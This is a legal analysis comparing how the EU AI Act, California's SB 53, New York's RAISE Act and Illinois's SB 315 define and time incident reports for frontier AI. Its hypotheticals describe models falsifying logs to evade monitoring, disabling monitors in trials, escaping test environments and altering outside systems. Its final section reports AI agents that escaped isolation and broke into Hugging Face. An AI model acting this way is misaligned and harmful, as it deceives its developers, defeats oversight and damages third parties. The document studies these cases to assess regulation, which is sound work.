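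The earliest of these is the Article 52 notification. Under the guidelines, a provider should estimate the computation it will use before it starts the large pre-training run, and notify the Commission within two weeks if the estimate exceeds 10^25 operations. The AI Office can therefore learn of a model months before anyone knows what it can do. The notice must give the estimate to two significant digits, with an allowed error of 30%, and explain how the provider reached it. A provider can argue in the notification that its model poses no systemic risk, but planned safeguards do not count towards that argument, and the provider's duties continue unless the Commission agrees.

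Training computation is currently almost the only trigger for this notice, so the notice is a poor signal of an unexpected advance. The guidelines also let providers exclude computation spent on exploratory research that leads to more efficient training techniques, so the work behind such an advance may not count towards the threshold.

The AI Office learns much more about capabilities from the framework and the Model Report. In the framework, a signatory explains how it assesses and limits systemic risks. For risks it divides into tiers of severity, it must also forecast when it will have a model above the highest tier its models have reached so far. Signatories must reassess the framework at least every 12 months after placing the model on the market, and sooner if there are reasonable grounds to believe that it is no longer adequate.

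The Model Report, which covers a particular model, must justify the provider's conclusion that the model's risks are acceptable and describe foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also describe how the provider uses the model to develop other models, and which techniques it intends to use to improve the model over the next six months, including any use of other AI systems. This gives the AI Office some information about automated AI research, but only at a fairly high level and only in connection with a model intended for the market. The AI Office may let a provider acting in good faith deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version without delay.

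Measure 7.5 comes closest to a general duty to inform. In the Model Report, signatories must give the AI Office the information it needs to understand whether the model's development, release or use results in "material changes in the systemic risk landscape". The Code's examples, none of which involves harm, include a scaling law (a measured relation between training resources and performance) that suggests a new way of improving models, a materially more efficient new architecture, and evidence that a model's written reasoning has become harder for people to follow. Because these are only examples, the measure can cover developments that the drafters did not foresee.

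The measure has no deadline of its own, however. It governs the contents of the Model Report, so the AI Office receives the information with the report or an update. Under Measure 7.6, a provider must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the model's risks has been "materially undermined". Possible grounds include a material change in the model's capabilities and a near miss involving that model or a similar one. The provider must finish the update within a "reasonable amount of time" and give the AI Office access within five business days of confirming it.

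Suppose that in February, shortly after filing its six-monthly update, a provider finds a much cheaper way to train future models. The discovery changes the risk landscape, but if it does not affect whether the model already on sale is safe, the provider can wait until August to report it. The provider can skip even the August update if the existing model's capabilities, propensities and access to tools have not changed, or if it will release a more capable model within a month.

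The Commission can fill some of these gaps by requesting information, and it can also evaluate models itself, but officials would need some reason to ask about a discovery that the company has not disclosed. In its guidelines, the Commission tries to address this by encouraging informal cooperation during training and stating that the AI Office "expects proactive reporting" from providers of models with systemic risk. Under Principle 11, a British bank would have to treat a regulator's reasonable expectation of this kind as binding. The AI Act has no equivalent rule, and the guidelines tie the expectation to the commitments in the Code or, for providers that have not signed it, to whatever they offer instead.

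### The literal reading and the purposive reading

How much a provider must report depends partly on whether it reads the Act literally or purposively. A literal reading keeps to the words of the definition, while a purposive reading interprets unclear words to serve the aim of the reporting duty. Signatories of the Code accept that purposive interpretation is "particularly important" for the Code because AI develops so quickly, but they and the AI Office cannot decide how a court should read the Act.

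The argument for reading Article 3(49) literally is that it is a closed list attached to a large fine, so a company should be able to work out from the published law whether it has to report. Officials should not be able to add new kinds of incident through guidelines that never went through Parliament. The legislature used the language of risk elsewhere, defining systemic risk partly by "reasonably foreseeable" effects, but chose different words for incidents. An agency can also handle a few reports of actual harm more easily than many worrying test results.

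Supporters of the purposive reading can point out that Article 3(49) refers to AI systems, so a provider reading it strictly literally could claim that its model is never the subject of a serious incident. Article 55(1)(c) would then have almost no effect, so the definition needs some adaptation for models. Article 55 is also meant to keep systemic risks under control, and a report that must wait until stolen weights have contributed to a death comes too late for that. The neighbouring duties to mitigate risk and secure the model make more sense if providers must also report serious failures of mitigation or security to the AI Office.

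The purposive reading seems clearly right about models and systems, because otherwise the clause would have little effect. It is plausible but less secure for cybersecurity breaches, where the provider can argue that none of the four harms has happened. It is weaker still for near misses and sudden gains in capability, because a court would have to drop the requirement of harm. A cautious provider should therefore report a theft of weights within five days, whatever it thinks of paragraph 103. If its newest model unexpectedly doubles the speed of its research, even a generous reading of Article 3(49) is unlikely to make that an incident, so the provider should look to the Model Report instead.

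## What must be reported under California's SB 53

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES whether or not it has put the model on the market. The compliance officer therefore avoids most of the scope problems that arise under the AI Act, but still needs to know how much computation went into the model, because the duty covers only frontier models. The statute encourages but does not require reports of incidents involving the company's smaller models.

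### The four categories of critical safety incident

Section 22757.11(d) of California's Business and Professions Code, which AGORA reproduces, defines a critical safety incident as any of the following:

1. unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their unauthorised modification or removal, that results in death or bodily injury
2. harm resulting from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
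3. loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
4. a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

Only the deception category can apply before anyone has suffered harm.

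Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies the weights of a company's best model. This may be the most damaging theft an AI company can suffer, but it does not fall within the weights category until it leads to an injury. If the service later uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers and a patient is injured as a result, the company must report the incident. One injury is enough, and it does not have to be serious. In Europe, the Commission would expect a report of the theft itself. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* considers this reading of the AI Act compelling but not binding.

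The catastrophic-risk category has a much higher threshold. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
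- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user.

If an unsupervised AI agent attacks a payment company and causes $1.2 billion of damage by corrupting its records, the developer must report it. The same attack would fall outside this category if it caused $900 million of damage, or if a criminal gang directed the agent throughout and the agent never evaded anyone's control. LawAI points out in its analysis of the whistleblower rules that the definition excludes cyberattacks that a human directs a model to commit, however large.

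SB 53 defines property as "tangible or intangible", so corrupted records count as property damage. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. The AI Act is less clear about corrupted records. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful federal government activity, harm to which the model did not materially contribute, and risks from information already publicly accessible in substantially similar form.

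SB 53 is less clear about how much harm must occur. If a model helped a terrorist make a biological weapon that could have killed thousands but killed eight, a prosecutor could argue that the model posed a catastrophic risk and that harm resulted from it. LawAI reads the category as covering only harm that reaches the threshold. That reading fits the word "materialization" better, because the deaths of more than 50 people did not occur. The statute may therefore not require the developer to report the attack, though a sensible developer would report it anyway.

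The loss-of-control category again requires only one injury. Suppose an agent escapes from a test environment, breaks into a clinic's booking system and deletes the day's appointments. The developer must report this if a patient misses dialysis and falls seriously ill, but not if the clinic rebooks everyone in time. The developer also would not have to report under this category if the agent destroyed $300 million worth of a company's data without injuring anyone. SB 53 does not define "loss of control", so a developer could argue that it never lost control of an agent that its engineers could have switched off at any time.

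The deception category requires the most judgement. Suppose a model that engineers use to maintain the company's training code copies the passwords to the servers holding its weights, then falsifies its activity logs to hide this from a monitoring program. The model has deceived its developer to defeat monitoring, and nobody was testing for this behaviour. The officer must then decide whether the episode demonstrates a materially increased risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. It probably does, since a model with those passwords might be able to copy itself elsewhere. But SB 53 provides no baseline for "increased" and no measure of "materially". If the model had falsified the logs only to hide that it had skipped software tests, the officer could reasonably decide not to report it.

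Falsified logs do not count if the developer set up the exercise to see whether the model would falsify them. This exemption covers only evaluations designed to elicit the behaviour, so unexpected deception during a test of programming skill can still be reportable. The category does not cover a model that gets around a control openly and leaves accurate logs, however important the control was, because the model has not used deception.

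### Deadlines and the contents of a report

The 15-day period starts when the developer discovers the critical safety incident. In the three categories that require harm, there is no incident until the harm has happened. Suppose a company finds on 3 March that someone has copied its weights, and learns on 1 July that the thief has used them in an attack that injured a patient. Its report is due by 16 July, more than four months after it discovered the theft.

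SB 53 does not define "discovering", which starts the 15-day reporting deadline. A developer that only suspects an incident could therefore argue that the 15 days have not begun, whereas New York's deadline can start from a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. In a letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations complained that a company may not know all the facts within 15 days.

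Developers must send the 24-hour notice of imminent danger to the police or another appropriate authority because, the committee explained, law enforcement can respond faster than Cal OES. The committee understood that the developer must still report to Cal OES within the usual 15 days.

The 24-hour deadline applies only once there is a critical safety incident. If a thief threatens to use stolen weights against a hospital the next day, SB 53 does not require the developer to call the police before the attack, because nobody has been hurt yet. LawAI similarly concludes that, outside the deception category, some harm must probably have happened already and more must be imminent. The committee seems to have expected a wider duty. Its example of an incident requiring immediate notice was a developer detecting that its model had helped to develop a bioweapon. That would not obviously fit any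 of the four categories before the weapon hurt anyone. Any responsible company would call the police in both cases, and other laws may require it to.

The report needs only four items: the date, a short and plain description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it was associated with internal use. For the stolen weights, a developer could probably cover all four in a short paragraph giving the relevant dates and stating that someone copied the weights and used them to attack a hospital, that the attack injured a patient, and that internal use played no part. The statute does not require the developer to explain how the thief gained access or what it has done to prevent another theft, though the EU's Code of Practice calls for both.

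A developer that learns more after filing "may file an amended report" but does not have to. If its engineers discover in August that the thief exploited a flaw in software that other AI companies also use, SB 53 does not require the developer to tell Cal OES. The statute does, however, prohibit the developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

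Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes an online portal where developers file reports. Members of the public can use it too, so the injured patient's hospital could report the attack even if the developer did not. Cal OES must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

Incident reports, reports from employees and the periodic summaries on internal use are all exempt from public records requests. The Legislature said disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Cal OES and the Attorney General may pass incident reports and employee reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. They must first strongly consider any risk to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security.

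### Penalties and equivalent federal rules

A large frontier developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the Attorney General can sue to recover it. Even for the smallest company in this category, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue, whereas fines under the AI Act can reach 3% of worldwide turnover. A smaller frontier developer must also report incidents, but the penalty clause does not apply to it. According to LawAI, the only publicly known frontier developers in January 2026 were OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI counted as large.

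Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for SB 53's reporting rules. The federal standard must be substantially equivalent to California's rules or stricter, and it must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It does not have to require reports to California, so Cal OES might receive no incident reports from the companies that follow it. A developer that chooses to follow the federal standard must declare its intention to Cal OES, and any failure to meet the standard then also violates California law. Cal OES must withdraw the designation if the standard stops meeting these conditions.

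### Summaries of internal-use risk assessments

A developer can learn much about a dangerous model before it hurts anyone, and Cal OES receives some of this information through periodic summaries. Section 22757.12(d) requires large frontier developers to send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" of their frontier models every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

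Suppose a company's engineers use an unreleased model to write code. Its safety team runs 100 trials to test whether the model will try to disable its monitoring program, and the model succeeds in three of them. The team then assesses the risk that the model will escape the company's control and cause a catastrophe. No critical safety incident has occurred, because nobody has been harmed and the trials were designed to elicit the behaviour, but the company must still send Cal OES a summary of the assessment.

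The committee considered these summaries particularly important because the most serious risks may emerge well before a model's release, and the public transparency reports cover only released models. An earlier version of the bill would have made companies publish the assessments, but the final text requires only confidential summaries. The business groups objected even to the summaries, calling the three-month schedule unnecessary and warning that Cal OES would have to protect the information from cybercriminals and foreign adversaries.

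This channel is weak because the duty applies only if the company has made an assessment. If a second company uses an equally dangerous model but never checks whether the model can disable its monitor, it has nothing to summarise. LawAI criticises SB 53 because a developer can limit what Cal OES learns by assessing internal use less thoroughly.

Another part of SB 53 limits this problem somewhat. A large frontier developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. It must follow the framework or face a penalty of up to $1 million. A company that promises to test its monitoring every month must therefore run the tests and summarise any resulting assessment of catastrophic risk.

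But the company writes its own framework. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objects that a company could declare that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it thinks them unimportant. The company could also drop a commitment by publishing a new version. SB 53 requires it to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change. That may embarrass a company that abandons its tests, but the statute does not require the justification to be good. ARI also points out that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies are following their frameworks.

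Section 22757.12(d) leaves other questions open. The definition of catastrophic risk lists "development, storage, use, or deployment" separately, so a developer could argue that an assessment of the danger that someone will steal stored weights does not concern "internal use". The clause also calls for "written updates, as appropriate", but does not make clear whether these update the schedule or the information about risk. A company may have to tell Cal OES about a serious change before its next summary is due if the updates include new information about risk, but can wait if they concern only the schedule.

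### Employee whistleblowing

Employees can also bring information to the authorities, even if the company has no duty to report it. SB 53 protects employees who disclose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists. This protection applies to "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

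If the company with the 100 trials played down the results, a member of its safety team could therefore go to the Attorney General, who would not have to wait for the next quarterly summary. The law also protects disclosures to a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Cal OES, which receives the company's summaries, is not on this list, so an employee who took the warning there might not have the same protection.

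Employees outside the covered group have narrower rights. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law, which now includes a developer's failure to report a critical safety incident, but it does not protect an employee who warns of a danger that involves no violation.

It is unclear who counts as a covered employee. LawAI thinks a broad reading could include anyone responsible for information security, while a narrow one might include only part of the safety team. The broad reading has some support in the text. California's Labor Code, which contains the whistleblower rules, defines a critical safety incident more broadly than the rules for developers' own reports do. Its definition covers foundation models below the frontier threshold and includes a theft of weights that causes only property loss. An engineer who protects the weights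 may therefore be a covered employee, even though the company would not have to report such a theft.

Neither law protects contractors. Legislators removed them from the bill in September 2025, and the committee noted that this left out red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) and auditors. LawAI considers this a significant gap because AI companies often use contractors for safety testing.

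The catastrophic-risk threshold may also discourage covered employees from reporting. LawAI worries that they will keep quiet because they cannot confidently judge whether a danger could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It contrasts SB 53 with New York's existing whistleblower law, which can apply to significant harm to one person.

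SB 53 requires large frontier developers to provide an internal channel through which employees can report concerns anonymously. The company must update the employee on its investigation every month and share the disclosures with its officers and directors every quarter, except any officer or director whom the employee accuses of wrongdoing. Good faith is enough to use the channel, but protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause, so an honest employee whose identity became known could have no claim under SB 53 if the company retaliated.

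The maximum administrative fine for retaliation is only $10,000 per violation, but an employee can also sue for damages. Once the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the retaliation, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. These rules deter retaliation, but they do not ensure that anyone acts on the employee's warning. LawAI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a developer has not broken the law.

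### Why legislators narrowed the triggers

The bill originally required reports of more events, according to a July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

| Category | Bill in July 2025 | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Any unauthorised access, modification or removal | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Catastrophic harm | More than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident, scheme or course of conduct | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
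| Loss of control | If it causes death, bodily injury, or damage to rights in money or property | Only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| Deception | Any deceptive technique used to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test for that behaviour | Only if it also demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |

The July version would have required a report as soon as the company discovered that a foreign intelligence service had copied its model weights. It also treated helping a human carry out a cyberattack as a dangerous capability, while the enacted law covers only attacks without meaningful human oversight. The lower casualty threshold is the only change in the table that widened the definition.

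The committee's September analysis lists the harm requirement among several changes made "to address opposition concerns". Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the law. Legislators were also trying to avoid a second veto. Governor Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, partly because he did not think it was based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems were developing.

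There were also policy arguments for a narrow law. The expert group that Newsom convened after the veto recommended concentrating on marginal risk, the danger AI models add beyond what people could already do with older tools such as search engines. In its findings, the Legislature favoured "targeted interventions" and warned against burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* explains that Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, followed the group's "trust, but verify" approach, under which companies disclose their practices and others can check their claims.

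Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* defends this restraint. It argues that the field has no agreed standards for dangerous behaviour, and that SB 53's reporting rules are meant to give policymakers the information they need to write better laws later. *Trust but Verify* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, likewise describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks before legislators commit to stronger rules.

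This is a good argument for limiting what companies must do about a risk, but a much weaker one for limiting what they must report. If legislators need evidence before they regulate, reports of stolen model weights and escaped AI agents are useful even when nobody gets hurt. The Carnegie report accepts that California will have to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

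A better reason for the harm requirement is certainty, since a company can usually establish whether an attack injured someone, while a duty to report every worrying event would require far more judgement. But certainty does not explain the change to the deception category, which was easier to apply in July, when companies did not have to estimate catastrophic risk. It is also a weak reason to require harm before a company must report stolen weights, because the theft is at least as easy to identify as an injury the thief causes with them abroad months later.

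### Criticisms of the reporting regime

In its recommendations for amending SB 53, written after the break-in at Hugging Face, LawAI identifies three major defects.

LawAI argues that the reporting thresholds are too high or too uncertain. Most of the definition of a critical safety incident applies only after harm, and the deception category depends on a judgement that LawAI believes a developer cannot make with confidence. This criticism seems right, and the uncertainty also makes the duty harder to enforce. If a company concludes that its model's deception did not materially increase catastrophic risk, the Attorney General would have to prove otherwise, probably with evidence the company holds.

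LawAI also finds that the reports contain too little detail. SB 53 does not authorise Cal OES to require a technical investigation or a follow-up report. The state has general investigative powers under other laws, but LawAI considers them insufficient for AI incidents. A brief first report is reasonable when a company has had only 15 days to work out what happened, but letting the company report nothing more once it knows the cause is much harder to defend.

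The remaining criticism is that SB 53 limits how the state can share the information it receives. Cal OES can share incident reports within California's government and with federal authorities, but not with other companies whose models might fail in the same way. It is unclear whether it can send them to other states. LawAI adds that SB 53 does not authorise sharing the internal-use summaries. If a summary revealed a way for models to disable monitoring software that five companies use, confidentiality would protect the company that reported it, but Cal OES would have no clear authority to warn the other four, leaving them and the public exposed.

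No California agency can correct the incident definition by itself. ARI argues that a federal version of SB 53 would need to let an agency adjust which incidents companies must report, because Congress can take years to amend a law. It considers this delay less of a problem in California, where the Legislature passes hundreds of bills a year. The state's November 2026 recommendations include expanded incident reporting, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

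## What must be reported under New York's RAISE Act

In June 2025 New York's legislature passed a bill that would have required AI companies to report many dangerous events before anyone was hurt. The version Governor Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 has the same four categories of critical safety incident as California's SB 53, and therefore the same gaps. New York's law differs mainly in its shorter deadline and the powers it gives a new state office.

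### The definition in the June 2025 bill

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the bill that passed in June, required developers to report "safety incidents". These included any known instance of "critical harm" and four other kinds of event:

- a frontier model autonomously doing something other than at a user's request
- the theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release or escape of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them
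- the critical failure of a technical or administrative control
- the unauthorised use of a frontier model.

Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. It had to involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that, without meaningful human intervention, did something that would be a serious crime if a human did it.

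A developer had to report any of the other four events only if it provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". This condition excluded minor incidents. An AI agent that renames a file unasked has acted autonomously, and a customer who borrows a colleague's password has used the model without authorisation, but neither event is evidence of a greater risk of critical harm, such as the death of 100 people. A developer would probably have had to report an agent that broke out of a test and copied its own weights to a rented server, even if engineers deleted the copy within an hour.

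### What the final version dropped

| Event | Bill passed in June 2025 | Final version of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Theft or escape of model weights | If it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Autonomous behaviour that no user requested | If it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Only if it fits another category, such as loss of control that causes death or bodily injury |
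| Critical failure of a control | If it shows an increased risk of critical harm | No separate category |
| Unauthorised use of a model | If it shows an increased risk of critical harm | No separate category |
| A model deceiving its developer to defeat controls or monitoring | No separate category, though it could count as autonomous behaviour or a failed control | If it shows materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test for that behaviour |
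| Harm on a very large scale | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |

Most importantly, the final version no longer covers the theft of model weights when no one has yet been injured. It also leaves out control failures that involve no deception by the model, unless they lead to one of the listed harms.

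The final version is broader in some respects. It has a lower casualty threshold, and a single injury caused with stolen weights requires a report even if the theft doesn't suggest a wider danger. It also applies to every frontier developer, while the June bill covered only companies that had spent more than $100 million on computation for training frontier models.

The reasons for dropping particular events are poorly documented. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Hochul opened negotiations with a near-verbatim copy of SB 53, and that legislators then won back the 72-hour deadline and the duty to report on a reasonable belief. In her signing memo, quoted in DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), Hochul describes the agreed changes as "certain clarifications" and does not explain why a company should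 not have to report a theft of model weights until someone is injured.

New York most likely copied California's definition to keep the two laws consistent. A company can use one definition in both states, and Morrison Foerster expects the amendments to ease some of the difficulties of complying with several state laws. But New York also adopted the compromises that California's legislators had made with opponents of their bill.

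### Who must report

The duty to report incidents applies to every frontier developer, but only for models "developed, deployed, or operating" at least partly in New York. Almost any widely available chatbot will meet this condition. If a company trains a model in Texas and only its California staff use it, the model may not meet the condition, so the company might not have to report to New York even if the model caused a death. Morrison Foerster notes that SB 53 has no express limit of this kind.

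The Act exempts accredited New York colleges and universities to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models. It also exempts the state-backed research consortium Empire AI.

### When the 72 hours start

In the New York State Senate's final text, the 72-hour reporting period starts with either a determination that an incident has occurred or "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. Hochul's December memo mentioned only the first trigger.

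The safer reading is that the reporting period runs from the earlier of the two starting points. A developer could argue that the word "or" lets it choose the later one, but that would defeat the purpose of the reasonable-belief wording. The test also depends on the facts the developer has learned, so a manager's refusal to draw the obvious conclusion should not delay the deadline.

Suppose an agent escapes from a test and alters a pharmacy's records, and a patient is hospitalised after taking the wrong dose. At 10 a.m. on Thursday 4 March 2027, the pharmacy sends the developer evidence of the injury and logs showing that the agent changed the records. The developer's investigators conclude on 12 March that they had lost control of the agent.

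In New York, the developer probably had enough information on 4 March, so its report is due by 10 a.m. on Sunday 7 March. The Act makes no exception for weekends. In California, the report is due by 19 March if the developer discovered the incident when the logs arrived, or by 27 March if it can persuade the Attorney General that it discovered the incident only when the investigation ended. New York's deadline is 12 to 20 days earlier.

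A short deadline helps much less when the definition causes the delay. In the previous section's example, a company found on 3 March that someone had copied its weights, and learned on 1 July that the thief had used them to injure a patient.

| Law or bill | Event that starts the deadline | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 bill | Discovery of the theft, if it showed an increased risk of critical harm | 6 March |
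| Final RAISE Act | News of the injury | 4 July |
| SB 53 | News of the injury | 16 July |

The report would come 12 days earlier under the final RAISE Act than under California's law, but it could have come more than four months earlier under the June bill.

### What the report contains and who receives it

The report must include the same four items as California's. The June bill did not require the item on whether the incident was associated with internal use. As in California, a developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to.

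Hochul's memo also said that a developer could describe the limits of its knowledge if an unaffiliated company had modified the model. The final text omits this but does not prevent a developer from describing those limits. Developers of models that anyone can download and alter may often need to do so.

Reports go to DIGIT, the new office in the Department of Financial Services. The June bill required them to go to the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division. Members of the public can also report suspected incidents to DIGIT, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. DIGIT does not have to review these public reports, and the same is true of the office that receives them in California.

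DIGIT may pass incident reports to "other governmental entities" and must consider sending them to the Attorney General where appropriate. The quoted phrase is not limited to New York agencies, so DIGIT could probably warn California or a federal agency. The wording does not expressly allow DIGIT to send the reports to other AI companies. The reports are exempt from public records requests.

### Penalties

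The maximum penalties for large developers are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of those in the June bill, and only the Attorney General can sue for them. DIGIT can separately fine a large developer $1,000 a day for operating in the state without a current disclosure statement, which identifies the company, its major owners and its contacts. A full year of these fines would total $365,000, a small sum for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

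The Attorney General's new AI unit will lead enforcement, and her office has encouraged AI workers to submit whistleblower complaints, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). Such complaints could reveal incidents that a company failed to report. But the RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections, as Morrison Foerster points out, so employees must rely on other state laws.

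### Summaries of internal-use risk assessments

The main weakness of New York's quarterly summaries, as with California's, is that a company that has made no assessment has nothing to submit. WRFA says companies must file quarterly assessments, which makes the duty sound stricter than it is.

New York does slightly more than California to make companies carry out assessments. A large developer must describe "in detail" in its published framework how it "handles" the risks of internal use, while California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. Route Fifty reports that legislators negotiated both changes to California's wording. As in California, the developer still decides which tests to promise.

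DIGIT also has express authority, which Cal OES lacks, to share the summaries with other governmental entities, such as a federal cybersecurity agency.

New York's summaries are less likely than those under SB 53 to provide urgent news between filing dates. The phrase "written updates, as appropriate" is ambiguous in SB 53, but in the RAISE Act it appears in the middle of the wording on how a developer arranges a different schedule with DIGIT, so it seems to mean updates to the schedule.

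The June bill did not require these summaries, but it did cover some internal use. It defined "deploy" to include using a model, except for training, developing or evaluating models or complying with the law, so a developer would have had to publish a safety protocol before its staff used a new model for, say, accounting. The protocol would also have had to describe tests of whether someone could use the model to create another frontier model in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. The final Act defines deployment as making a model available to third parties and does not specifically require those tests.

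### Whether the new office could add reporting duties

Section 1429 authorises DIGIT to make rules to implement the Act. DIGIT "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if it determines that they would facilitate safety and transparency. The section's examples include information after a critical safety incident and the transmission of developers' frameworks, but DIGIT is not limited to them. The June bill gave no agency a comparable power.

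DIGIT cannot change the definition of a critical safety incident, because the statute sets it. A rule could clarify terms such as "loss of control", but it could not remove the requirement that the loss of control cause death or bodily injury.

DIGIT might instead leave the definition alone and create a separate reporting requirement. For example, it could require large developers to notify it of any theft of weights within 72 hours, whether or not anyone was hurt. A developer might object that the Act lets DIGIT only "consider" such requirements, not impose them, but this objection is weak because the sentence appears under the heading "Rulemaking authority" and an agency would not normally need statutory authority just to consider something. Morrison Foerster reads the section as allowing DIGIT to impose new requirements.

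The developer would have a better argument from the Act's history. Legislators passed a bill that covered thefts of model weights even if no injury had yet occurred, then replaced it with one that leaves out such thefts. A court might decide that DIGIT cannot use a regulation to restore what legislators removed. DIGIT could reply that the same amendment gave it an open-ended power to require more information. The text supports DIGIT, but the outcome is uncertain enough that a large developer might well sue.

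Additional reports on internal deployment should be easier to defend, because the Act already regulates the risks of internal use and Section 1429 does not limit new reports to incidents. DIGIT could plausibly require a large developer to notify it before using a new model extensively inside the company. It would be harder for DIGIT to make the existing summaries monthly, because the statute sets a three-month schedule unless the developer requests another.

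DIGIT has the clearest authority to require follow-up reports, since Section 1429 expressly mentions information after an incident. DIGIT could therefore require a developer to explain an incident's cause once the developer knows it, which Cal OES cannot do under SB 53. A large developer that ignored any of these new duties would probably face the Act's ordinary penalties, because those penalties apply to failures to submit a document required "under this article".

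It is harder to predict whether DIGIT will use this power. Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, only in September 2026. She also said the state could require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Such a mandate would probably need new legislation because it does not concern reporting or publication.

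### Illinois's SB 315

Illinois adopted the same four categories of critical safety incident in July 2026, in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). From 1 January 2027, frontier developers must report incidents to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. The 72-hour period starts when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, and the law does not include a determination as an alternative starting point. Incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury also require notice to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large frontier developers must send the agency summaries of any internal-use risk assessments, normally every three months. From 2028 they must also hire independent auditors each year, publish a redacted version of the audit report and send it to both authorities.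 The audit covers the section of the law on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. Incident reporting is in a different section, so the auditor does not have to check directly whether the company reported every incident.

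## The AI agent incidents of 2026 tested against each law

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were training or testing broke into or misused other organisations' computer systems. An AI agent is a model with tools that let it carry out long tasks on its own. The definitions in California's and New York's reporting laws probably cover none of the four incidents examined here, mainly because nobody is known to have been injured. The EU AI Act may cover them, depending on how a court reads it. A general duty to inform, like the one that applies to British banks, would very likely have covered all four.

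### The attack on Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could attack computer systems. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released to the public on 9 July, and the other was a more capable research model that it never meant to release. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities and had tried to isolate the agents from the internet. The agents escaped this isolation, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test, and broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, they obtained passwords and some internal data and copied four private collections of source code.

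Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI did. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that by 16 July Hugging Face had published an account of the attack and reported it to law enforcement, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer checking on its own data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to investigate odd activity in its research systems, and on 20 July it found evidence that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. It told Hugging Face that day and announced the incident on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

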